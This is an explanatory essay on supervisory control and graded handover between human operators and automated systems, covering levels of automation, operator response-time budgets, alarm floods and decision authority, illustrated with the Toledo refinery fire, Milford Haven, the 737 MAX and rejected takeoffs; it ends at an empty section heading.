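# Mixed-initiative control and graded handover between operators and automated systems

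## What it means to supervise automation and hand over control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automatic equipment, monitors it, and steps in when it can no longer handle the situation. Refineries, nuclear plants and airliners run this way for most of their operating hours. The equipment continuously moves valves or control surfaces, and the person acts only occasionally. Control sometimes has to change hands, so someone must decide beforehand who may start the change, whether it happens all at once or in stages (a graded handover), and what the equipment does if it needs a person and nobody responds.

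Several of these problems occurred in one day at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the events of 20 September 2022 almost minute by minute. A leak that morning had forced the crew to shut down one unit and bypass another. This left only one place to send naphtha, the light liquid that comes off the top of the crude oil tower. At 4:56 p.m. a board operator, one of the people who run the units from control-room screens, began cutting the light crude oil in the tower's feed to make less naphtha. By 5:10 the feed contained no light crude, which had made up about a third of it, or 26,000 barrels a day. A pump on the heavy crude line automatically sped up to keep the total flow constant.

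The new mixture took about 40 minutes to reach the tower. Temperatures climbed, and the drum that collects the naphtha went from 47 to 89 percent full within five minutes. The operators sent the excess into the bypassed unit, unaware that the day shift had closed a valve on its outlet. Naphtha overflowed from there into a drum that normally holds only fuel gas. Two employees, brothers, tried to empty that drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and both men died.

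The Board defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance that the basic control system cannot cope with. At that point, the operator has to switch from supervising the process to controlling it. The Toledo crew had been at or near that point for almost twelve hours. In that time the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, about 52 every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes is too many for a person to handle. The refinery had no automatic stop on the flow into the tower that overflowed, so the operators' response to alarms was the only safeguard that could have prevented the overflow.

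### Sharing control and trading control

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) distinguishes two basic ways for a person and a machine to divide work. When they share control, both work on the same function at the same time. When they trade control, they take turns performing it.

Control can be shared in three ways. Extension means one party adds to what the other can do. On some aircraft, for example, the pilot can push on the controls while the autopilot is flying if its manoeuvre seems too weak. Relief means the machine reduces the person's load, as when a car's lane-keeping system supplies part of the steering force. Partition splits the function into complementary parts. The Toledo feed was a partition, since the operator chose how much light crude went in and the pump's controller held the total. Both did their part correctly, but the result was a sudden swap of light crude for heavy,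 which upset the tower.

Pilots routinely trade control with the automation during a flight. They usually handle both the lateral and the vertical path during takeoff. In the climb, they may keep the lateral path and give the vertical one to the automation. They often hand over both in the cruise and may take one back in the descent.

At about 7:10 p.m. on the evening before the Toledo fire, an operator partly closed the valve that controls the water level in the bottom of the naphtha drum. The valve was in manual mode, so the operators had to keep the level steady themselves. The level rose for four and a half hours and stopped at a gauge reading of 69 percent. The refinery had recently changed the gauge, and water now spilled over into the naphtha line at a reading of 69 percent instead of 100. Nobody had told the operators, and the drum looked as if it had room to spare. The U.S. Chemical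 Safety Board concluded that the water that spilled over set off the cascade that led to the next morning's leak.

Whether an arrangement counts as sharing or trading depends partly on how the function is defined. A pilot who steers while the automation manages the climb is sharing the function "fly the flight path" and trading the function "manage altitude". The distinction is still useful because the two raise different design questions. Sharing raises the question of which tasks should go to the person and which to the computer, while trading raises the question of when to hand control over and when to take it back. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on supervising automated air defence, takes these questions from the engineer Thomas Sheridan.

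### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced the ten-level scale of automation that most later work uses. The scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic. The middle column below condenses Sheridan's later, simplified wording, and the right-hand column follows from it.

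| Level | What the computer does | If the operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
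| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the computer so decides | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator | The action goes ahead |

The important step is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, the computer cannot act without a person's agreement, so a slow or distracted operator causes only delay. At level 6, the operator can still overrule the computer, but only by noticing the announcement, judging it and pressing the button in time. Inagaki therefore treats level 5 as the highest level at which a human has final authority. His example of level 6 is a ground-collision system for combat aircraft, which gives a "pull-up" warning and then flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not react.

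A veto can be of little use if the operator has too little time to exercise it. Suppose a plant computer announces that it will close a feed valve in 30 seconds, but the operator needs 45 seconds to find the right screen and work out whether closing is safe. The operator formally holds a veto, but the valve closes unreviewed every time. At Toledo's average rate of about one alarm every twelve seconds, two or three other alarms would also have arrived in those 30 seconds. This doesn't make level 6 a bad choice, since a valve that closes unreviewed may be far better than one that stays open. Who should have the last word is a separate question, and the answer can differ from one decision to the next.

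A whole system rarely sits at one level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers set the level separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Inagaki illustrates them mostly from the cockpit:

- Acquiring information includes filtering it. If an engine catches fire late in the takeoff roll, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet.
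- Analysis turns raw data into something more usable, such as the predicted trends on the large screens of newer nuclear control rooms.
- A collision-avoidance system automates the decision when it tells the pilots to climb. They should begin within five seconds but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, which makes it level 4.
- The same system has no means of moving the controls, so action stays with the pilots.

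Low automation of action also has risks. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a terrain warning and applied full thrust, but the speed brakes they had extended earlier stayed out and the aircraft hit the ground. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

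At Toledo, sensors and alarms delivered far more information than anyone could use, and the operators had to piece it together themselves. At 7:04 p.m., eighteen minutes after the fire began, a board operator realised that naphtha was reaching the fuel gas drum through the bypassed unit.

### Who may start the change

Levels of automation describe a division of work at one moment. The idea that the division should change during operation goes back to William Rouse, who worked on a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois that began in 1974. The project applied artificial intelligence to cockpits, and the researchers found that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Lists of what people do better and what machines do better did not help, since either could often do the task acceptably. In papers from 1976 and 1977, Rouse proposed letting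 the allocation change with the situation.

This became adaptive automation, in which the level of automation changes during operation according to set criteria and the system can start the change. The criteria might be an engine failure, a missed response or a measured rise in workload. In adaptable automation, the level changes only when the operator chooses. Inagaki describes a crew who have set up an automatic landing. Because of a strong south wind, the air traffic controller sends them to the opposite runway, which has no equipment for automatic landings, so they disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The crew took over control, but no criterion in the automation triggered the change, so the case is not adaptive.

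Rouse favored letting the system initiate changes in the division of work because people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for asking. But the operator then also has to monitor whether the automation is about to change that division, and judge whether it should.

Mixed-initiative interaction is the broader idea that either the person or the system may start an action, a question or a change in who does what. The term comes from research on dialogue and software assistants, and *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, 1999), a set of three short essays, popularized it. Marti Hearst's introduction defines it as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. James Allen's essay classifies the kinds of initiative in a dialogue, Eric Horvitz's deals with software that reasons about its own uncertainty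 when it offers help, and Curry Guinn's covers how such systems could be evaluated. The definition has never been quite settled. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) had to draw on several definitions from human-computer interaction to put together one for robots. Hearst's definition also leaves open the hard problem of how to decide "the most appropriate time", since the person's and the system's judgments of it may differ.

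### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who watch automation instead of controlling the process gradually lose what they need to take over well. Hawley and colleagues describe a loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness, which is the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. The classic statement of the problem is "Ironies of Automation" (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operator. The operator then gets no regular practice at controlling, spends the shift on tiring monitoring, and must step in on the rare occasions when intervening is most difficult. Automation therefore increases the need for training rather than reducing it. Toledo fits this account only partly, because its operators had been struggling with the tower all day, not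 just monitoring it. But the refinery coordinator on the night shift told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that", with so many units down around a running tower, and had no technical guidance for it. Measuring how much worse people perform when they take over from failed automation requires experiments.

### The case against levels

The main objection to level scales is that a number doesn't show how person and machine depend on each other. At Toledo, the operator cut the light crude by hand, which is level 1. The pump sped up without anyone's approval, which is level 7 or higher. Both ratings are fair, but they don't show that cutting the crude would make the pump speed up.

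Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that levels of automation predict much about human performance in complex plants. They re-examined a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which supported such predictions, and found that only four of the experiments had included anyone other than students. To those four they added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Of the fifteen rank correlations between level of automation and measures such as task performance, workload and situation awareness, twelve are zero. These zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the method treats any difference short of statistical significance as a tie, so an experiment too small to detect an effect also produces a zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts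 about the method. Still, the results leave very little support for the predictions in the settings where mistakes do the most harm.

Practitioners have also had trouble with levels-of-automation scales. A US aviation working group found in 2013 that several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped them after some experience because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management computer in ways that do not fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

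Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who accepts many of the criticisms. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one criticism he discusses is that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber keeps the scales because they are handy and because his field has nothing better to give designers. The lack of an alternative is poor support for a safety case, but the scales' convenience has kept them in use. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still uses the ten levels to describe AI agents, grouping them into no autonomy (1 to 4), partial (5 and 6) and high (7 to 10). That grouping is unfortunate for handover because it combines levels 5 and 6 and so hides the point between them at which an operator's silence begins to count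 as consent.

The scale is best used to describe one function at one moment. A designer who uses it this way has to write down what happens if the operator does nothing, and that answer does not depend on any theory of human performance.

### The choices in a handover design

A designer or assessor has to settle the following, roughly in this order, since the early answers limit the later ones:

1. How long does the process leave before an action comes too late, and how long does the operator need to notice, diagnose, decide and act?
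2. Who has the final say over each decision?
3. Which events or measurements trigger a change of control?
4. Which steps of a procedure go to the operator, and which to the system?
5. How does the system show its doubt, and when should it stop and ask?
6. Does control pass all at once or in stages?
7. What does the system do when no answer comes, and what have systems already in service done in that position?
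8. How can one test the design before people depend on it?

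## Comparing the time available with the time an operator needs

An operator can serve as a safeguard only if there is time to act. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which acting still helps. The time required is how long the operator takes to notice that sign, find its cause, decide what to do and do it. Engineers can usually calculate the time available from the physics of the plant, but the time required depends on people, who vary a great deal. When a comparison of the two is wrong, the error is usually in the estimate of the time required.

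### Building the budget

Suppose a cooling pump fails on a chemical reactor, and the reactor will reach its temperature limit 30 minutes later unless someone opens a valve to a backup supply. The figures here are illustrative.

| Minute | Event | Stage that has just ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pump fails | |
| 4 | A temperature alarm sounds | Wait for the first cue |
| 5 | The operator notices it | Detection |
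| 11 | The operator traces it to the pump | Diagnosis |
| 13 | The operator chooses the backup supply | Decision |
| 16 | A colleague has walked to the valve and opened it | Action |
| 22 | The temperature stops rising | Delay before the action takes effect |
| 30 | Without the backup, the reactor would have reached its limit | |

The crew has 20 of the 30 minutes in which to act. The alarm sounds at minute 4, and the backup water takes six minutes to work, so the valve must be open by minute 24. The crew needs 12 minutes, which leaves a margin of eight. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses similar terms in its calculation: the whole time window, the delay until the cue, the median response time and the time needed to carry out the action.

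The start and end of the time budget are easy to forget because the operator does nothing during them. At Toledo, the original feed change took about 40 minutes to reach the tower, and a correction would have taken just as long. By the time the temperatures moved, changing the feed back was no longer a quick remedy.

### Rules for nuclear plants

In nuclear safety analysis, to "credit" an operator's action means to count on it when showing that the plant survives an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been concerned since the 1970s about how soon after an accident begins it can credit such actions. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, which describes an issue identified in 1978, existing plants needed operators to act in certain transients. In some pressurised-water reactors, staff also had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injection to recirculation after a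 pipe break. The time available for this depended on the size of the break.

ANSI/ANS-58.8 is the American standard for safety-related operator actions at nuclear power plants. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that the 1984 edition contained simple timing tests, which designers used in the early stages of design to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or whether automatic equipment had to do it. Under the 1994 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, an action earned credit only if it met set time requirements. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate, track and document the times. This addition is sensible because a locked door or a smaller night shift can make an old measurement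 wrong.

In *Early initiation of safety systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors that safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without anyone having to start, adjust or disable them. German practice uses the same period. ONR counts from when the need for protection is first indicated, whereas some safety analyses count from the start of the fault. If the first indication comes ten minutes into the fault, counting from the start of the fault leaves the operator only 20 minutes.

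For mild and fairly common faults, a fixed half-hour wait can be far longer than a crew needs, and an analysis that assumes nobody acts until then understates the plant's safety margin. The rule also doesn't show that operators will be able to act once the half hour is over. It is useful because it settles early which functions need automatic equipment, before anyone is tempted to assume that operators will act quickly.

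Where a plant does rely on people, the assessor needs evidence about the particular action. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), also known as NUREG-1852, deals with work outside the control room after a fire. It uses four points on a timeline:

- T0: someone or something detects the fire.
- T1: the crew has confirmed the fire and located it.
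- T2: the crew has finished the action and checked that it worked.
- T3: the time available runs out.

To obtain T1 and T2, a crew acts out the response, including fetching procedures and tools, walking to the equipment and reporting back. T2 plus a margin must come no later than T3. Some actions respond to a failure that the fire causes later, such as a valve closing by itself. For those, the analyst assumes the failure happens at the worst moment. A diesel generator might last three minutes after losing its cooling water.

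The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible even if a crew completes it in time in only one attempt out of three. It is reliable only if different crews can dependably repeat it in somewhat different conditions. A demonstration can't include everything that slows people down in a real fire, such as smoke, hoses across the floor, a stiff valve wheel or a radio that cuts out, so the time margin has to cover what the demonstration leaves out.

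In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of experts how large the margin between the time available and the time needed should be. Their work suggested a factor of two, so if operators take 15 minutes in a demonstration, the plant should have 30 minutes available. The NRC later abandoned the rule that would have used this figure. It now offers the exercise as an example of how to think about uncertainty and does not require the factor. That caution seems right, because doubling is a reasonable first check, but whether it is enough depends on how much crews differ.

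### Alarms as protection layers

Process plants usually consider operator response one alarm at a time. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident on its own. An alarm can be part of one, but the layer also includes the person who hears it and their response.

ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms, defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so a message that calls for no action is not an alarm, however important it looks. The standard uses the term "allowable response time" for the longest interval between the alarm and the corrective action that still avoids the consequence. There is no universal figure for this interval, but companies commonly require at least ten minutes for a simple action from the control room, and more if someone has to go out to the plant.

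IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, is relevant mainly because it limits how much risk reduction an analyst can credit to the alarm. If a layer of protection works through the ordinary control system, the analyst can credit it with cutting the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten at most, which means assuming that it fails at least one time in ten. EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an association of equipment users, advises against assuming a failure rate below one in 100 for any operator response, even a very simple one supported by several alarms.

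All of this assumes that the operator can find the alarm. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and the crew spent the morning trying to stabilize it. Early that afternoon, a pipe failed in the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons that exploded and injured 26 people.

The Health and Safety Executive investigated the refinery explosion, and its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open. The screens gave the operators no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, they faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds, about five times the average rate at Toledo.

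Suppose an operator takes ten seconds to read and judge an alarm, an illustrative and rather generous speed. The 275 alarms would then take 46 minutes, or 23 minutes each for two people who shared them perfectly and did nothing else. In practice people silence alarms in batches, including the one that matters. A time budget that allows one minute for detection, as in the reactor example, is therefore realistic only while alarms are fairly infrequent. A serious fault tends to set off many alarms at once, so operators are likely to exceed that minute when prompt detection matters most.

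Alarm load was only part of the problem. The crew had hours to respond, and HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Extra time helps little if the display shows a closed valve as open. The lessons drawn by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, include documenting an operator response for every alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what one person can monitor. IChemE also says that a very high liquid level in the flare drum, the vessel that catches liquid on its way to the flare, should trigger prompt removal of the liquid.

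### Response times in the cockpit

Pilots often have only seconds to respond, while plant operators have minutes. A pilot must start a collision-avoidance manoeuvre within five seconds of the first instruction, and must respond within 2.5 seconds if the system then strengthens or reverses it. The shorter limit is plausible because the pilot is already alert, has a hand on the controls and does not have to diagnose the problem, since the display shows what to do.

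The Boeing 737 MAX had no such help for a fault in its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the air, so a false reading could set it off. A sensor read far too high on both the Lion Air flight that crashed on 29 October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019. All 189 people on the first flight and all 157 on the second died.

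*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had judged the risk of unwanted tail movement. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and take "immediate action" to correct it, an assumption that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The grade determined how much protection the design needed, so the optimistic assumption about response time also reduced the protection required in the equipment.

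Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it moved the tail directly and did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. This made the problem much easier to diagnose. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. The airline crews had all that plus a shaking column, which warns of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered, in either the tests or the safety assessment, how these alerts together would affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

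The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft describes a 2012 Boeing simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway of the tail trim and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to the fault. Boeing mentioned the episode in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that another Boeing pilot reacted more quickly. Two pilots are too few to establish how often a response will be slow, but one trained pilot taking more than ten seconds shows that four was not a safe upper limit. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its response-time assumptions were incorrect.

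Even a correct figure for the time a pilot needs to respond once would not have accounted for repeated activations. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered every push until the last few. Boeing had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one, according to a presentation it gave the FAA after the crash.

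The Ethiopian crew did use the switches that disconnect the electric trim. This stopped further trim movement but left the nose trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data indicate that the switches were back on shortly before the final dive. In the reactor table's terms, the crew had completed an action but had not yet got its effect.

A third crew had met the fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They used the switches to turn off the trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. In its risk analysis after the first crash, the FAA assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond properly, but still predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if MCAS stayed as it was. The House Transportation Committee thought 99 was much too high. Even if the FAA's assumption was right,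 a failure rate of one in 100 is alarming when a whole fleet depends on the response.

### Why the slow responses matter

If a system allows operators only the median time to take over, half of them will not have enough, and the median shows little about how long the slowest take. Published takeover times are easier to find for driving than for control rooms. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulated, highly automated car to take back control when prompted, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only watching and 6.1 when they were reading, but individual times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have been taking their time, so the study does not give a limit for emergencies.

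Response times often fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Most responses then cluster fairly close together, with a long tail of slow ones. Two numbers describe the curve: the median, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The share of late responses is

share late = 1 − Φ( ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ spread )

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the reactor example the time available is 20 minutes and the median 12, and ln(20 ÷ 12) is 0.51. With a spread of 0.5, the value in the outer brackets is 1.02, and about 15 percent of responses come too late. With a spread of 0.25 it is 2.04, and about 2 percent do.

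The averages differ little, at 13.6 minutes in the first case and 12.4 in the second, and both are well under 20. But a plant that needs the operator to succeed nine times out of ten can accept only the second case. In the first, late responses alone use up the one-in-ten failure allowance, leaving no room for wrong diagnoses or alarms that never sound.

The same formula gives a rough value for each possible improvement. These figures are illustrative too.

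| Change to the reactor example | Available (min) | Median (min) | Spread | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Crews respond more alike | 20 | 12 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Time available is twice the median | 24 | 12 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Alarm comes five minutes earlier | 25 | 12 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Diagnosis takes four minutes less | 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Slower process doubles the time available | 40 | 12 | 0.5 | 1% |

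In the third row, a factor of two still leaves one response in 12 too late, whereas with a spread of 0.25 it would leave about one in 350. A designer who has timed only one crew knows roughly where the middle of the curve lies but almost nothing about its width. The designer learns more by timing several crews, including a tired one and an inexperienced one, than by timing the best crew several times.

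The curve also rests on the optimistic assumption that every crew eventually takes the right action. A crew that has settled on the wrong explanation may never do so, even with more time.

### Unrealistic budgets and what to do about them

An assessor can spot many weak time budgets without redoing the calculation. One sign is the word "immediately" in place of a number, as the 737 MAX showed. Another is a required time taken from a single rehearsed run, or from a test in which only the relevant alarm sounded. Some budgets leave out the time needed to walk to the valve, or for the process to respond once the valve is open. Staffing can also be a problem, because the NRC does not accept that the same person can fight the fire and carry out the manual action, and a night shift may have no one else available.

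A subtler warning sign is when an analyst increases the estimate of the time available after the first comparison fails. The NRC lets a plant replace a very cautious estimate with a more realistic one, and this can be legitimate. But an analyst who already knows what answer is needed will find it easier to question the assumptions that prevent it.

If the operator has too little time, the simplest remedy is often to shorten the response. The NRC suggests keeping equipment where the crew will use it, changing the route or dividing the work among more people. Better diagnosis can save more time. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop standards for cockpit tools that show which failure matters most when many alerts arrive together. It also wanted proper methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that such methods were lacking.

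Earlier warning lengthens the time available, but a more sensitive alarm will also produce more false alarms. If operators learn to ignore it, they will take longer to detect a real problem and lose the time gained. Slowing the process gives operators more time without adding false alarms. A larger vessel takes longer to fill, and a gradual change of feed gives people time to see its effects as they develop. The Toledo operator removed all the light crude in 14 minutes, well before the tower could show any effect. Smaller steps, with a wait after each, would have let the crew see the effect of one before making the next. Slowing the process lowers output or requires a bigger plant, though, and a larger vessel may also hold more hazardous material.

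For some events, none of this gives operators enough time, so equipment has to act first, for example through an automatic trip that stops a feed or shuts down a reactor. ONR's half hour works this way, with automatic systems holding the plant within its limits while the operators find out what has happened.

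## Choosing who has the final say over each decision

An automatic trip takes one decision away from the operators because they could not make it in time. Most decisions are less clear-cut, and for each one the designer has to choose who holds decision authority, the right to overrule the other party. The party with authority does not have to do the work. A captain can let the autopilot fly for ten hours and still have authority over it, because the captain can disconnect it by pressing one button.

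### The human-centred principle and its critics

Charles Billings, who wrote about cockpit automation for NASA, and the human-factors researcher David Woods held that a person must always keep final authority over automation. Under this human-centred principle, only the operator may decide when control of a function passes between the operator and the automation. This rules out levels 6 to 10 of the ten-level scale, where the computer can act without the operator's consent.

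One good reason for the principle is that, as Inagaki points out, computers can fail through broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. The software on the 737 MAX, for example, acted on a false reading. Another reason is that people usually expect whoever is responsible for a system's safety to be in command of it.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) make the reverse argument in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. If an emergency leaves almost no time to decide, it makes little sense to blame the operator just because they formally held all the authority.

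Rouse objected that overloaded people are the least able to ask for help, since anyone with the attention to instruct and monitor a computer aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. This fits an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993), cited by Inagaki, in which tired participants doing several tasks at once became less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to.

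Inagaki, in *Supervisory Control and Decision Making*, adds a mathematical argument. Let D be the set of all ways to divide authority, and E the smaller set in which a person always has the last word. If f(x) measures how well the system performs under arrangement x, then

max f(x) over D ≥ max f(x) over E

because every arrangement in E is also in D. This is certainly true, but it compares the best choice in each set, and a real designer may not find the best choice. The larger set also contains more bad ones. And f has to include everything that matters, such as the cost of operators not knowing what the computer will do next.

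Accidents give each side some support. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany, although both had collision-avoidance systems. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes how the systems coordinated their advice, telling one crew to descend and the other to climb. Both crews descended. Whether pilots can safely overrule such advice therefore depends on what the other aircraft is doing.

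Inagaki also uses the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The pilot had accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and pushed the nose down to land anyway. The autopilot countered the push as if it were a disturbance, until the aircraft stalled. Inagaki argues that the automation should have had the authority to drop its old goal and adopt the pilot's latest one. But the case supports the human-centred principle at least as well, because the automation resisted the pilot's latest wish.

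### An engine failure during takeoff

Inagaki's main evidence comes from the decision to stop or continue a takeoff when an engine fails, which is rare, simple to state and made in very little time. V1, the takeoff decision speed, is roughly the highest speed at which a pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue on its remaining engines and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1 and continue if it fails at V1 or above.

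The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and pull back the throttles. That is at most half the four seconds that FAA guidance allowed pilots for reacting to a runaway tail trim. At an illustrative V1 of 150 knots, an airliner covers about 77 metres of runway every second.

Pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one rejection in 1,000 ends with the aircraft overrunning the runway. These figures come from Inagaki's chapter in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), edited by Scerbo and Mouloua. In 58 percent of those accidents and incidents, the pilot had begun to stop above V1, the speed above which the rule is to continue the takeoff. Overruns therefore occur in only about one in three million takeoffs, but most of them involve a wrong decision.

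In Inagaki's model, an engine-failure alert may be false. The pilot needs time to react, and may misjudge whether the alert is true or be unable to tell. A pilot who can't tell either trusts the alert and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as working. Wrong or late actions cause losses that depend on the situation. Inagaki compares the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, for a computer and for a pilot under each of these two policies.

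| When the alert comes | Who can still start to stop by V1 | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Pilot |
| Near V1 | Computer, and a pilot who reacts promptly | Depends on the probabilities and costs |
| Nearer still | Computer only | Depends on the probabilities and costs |
| Almost at V1 | Neither | Computer, which continues the takeoff |

When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot can think for a moment without using up much of the runway needed for stopping. In that time, the pilot can spot a false alert that the computer would have acted on.

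When the alert comes just before V1, it hardly matters whether it is true, because the aircraft should take off if it is false and has no time to stop if it is true. The computer only has to compare two speeds and continue the takeoff. A pilot may correctly judge that the engine failed before V1 but start braking after V1, which is dangerous. The computer therefore has authority here only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki thinks no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to take off.

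In the third row, the harder case, only the computer can react quickly enough to stop the aircraft. Suppose the pilot needs two seconds to react, the computer needs 0.2, and the aircraft accelerates at two metres per second squared. This case then lasts 1.8 seconds, during which the aircraft gains about seven knots. An airline would have to decide whether covering that range of speeds justifies letting the computer reject a takeoff by itself.

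At every stage before V1, a pilot who cannot tell whether the alert is true has a lower expected loss by distrusting it than by trusting it. Inagaki calls this attitude "go-mindedness", and an airline can teach it without transferring any authority.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, and they hold all other costs fixed for simplicity. Suppose one alert in ten is false and the computer acts on every alert. If each needless stop costs 20 units, the computer's expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The pilot recognises false alerts but sometimes hesitates, so the pilot's expected loss is the chance of hesitation times its cost. The computer does better when

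chance of hesitation > 2 ÷ cost of hesitation

Near V1, while the computer can still stop the aircraft, the loss from hesitation might be 50, so the computer does better once the pilot's chance of hesitating passes 4 percent. At low speed, with plenty of runway left, the loss might be only 5, so the pilot should keep authority unless that chance passes 40 percent. A pilot who hesitates one time in ten should therefore have authority at low speed but not near V1.

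The answer depends on the example's assumption that a needless stop causes the same loss at every speed. In fact, it does less harm at low speed than at high speed. If the loss at low speed were 2 instead of 20, the computer's expected loss would fall to 0.2 and the threshold would also be 4 percent. An assessor should therefore ask how both losses change with speed, because an analysis that varies only one can favour either party.

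### Whether a better display is enough

If pilots make the wrong decision because they misread the alert, a clearer alert might let them keep authority. The usual alert indicates that an engine has failed, and the pilot must work out whether that means "stop" (before V1) or "go" (after it). Inagaki concluded in 2000 that such conventional warnings do not reduce accidents from rejected takeoffs.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested an alternative that left the pilot in charge. A display that gave a direct "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the conventional "Engine Failure" caution. But an "Abort" message that is right when it appears can be wrong a second later, a weakness they call time-fragility. They suggested that this could affect people's trust in the automation and their confidence in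 themselves, and they tried a display that shows how soon the advice will expire.

The same three researchers also compared improved displays with an arrangement in which authority passed between person and computer. According to Inagaki, the displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did. Based on the model, the likely reason is the time a pilot needs to respond. Almost at V1, a pilot who sees "Go" does as well as the computer, because the pilot only has to carry on. Just before that, the pilot needs time to read "Abort" and act on it, however the message is worded. A computer also has an advantage in any test built around V1, because it can apply a rule about speed almost instantly.

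### Pipe faults in a simulated plant

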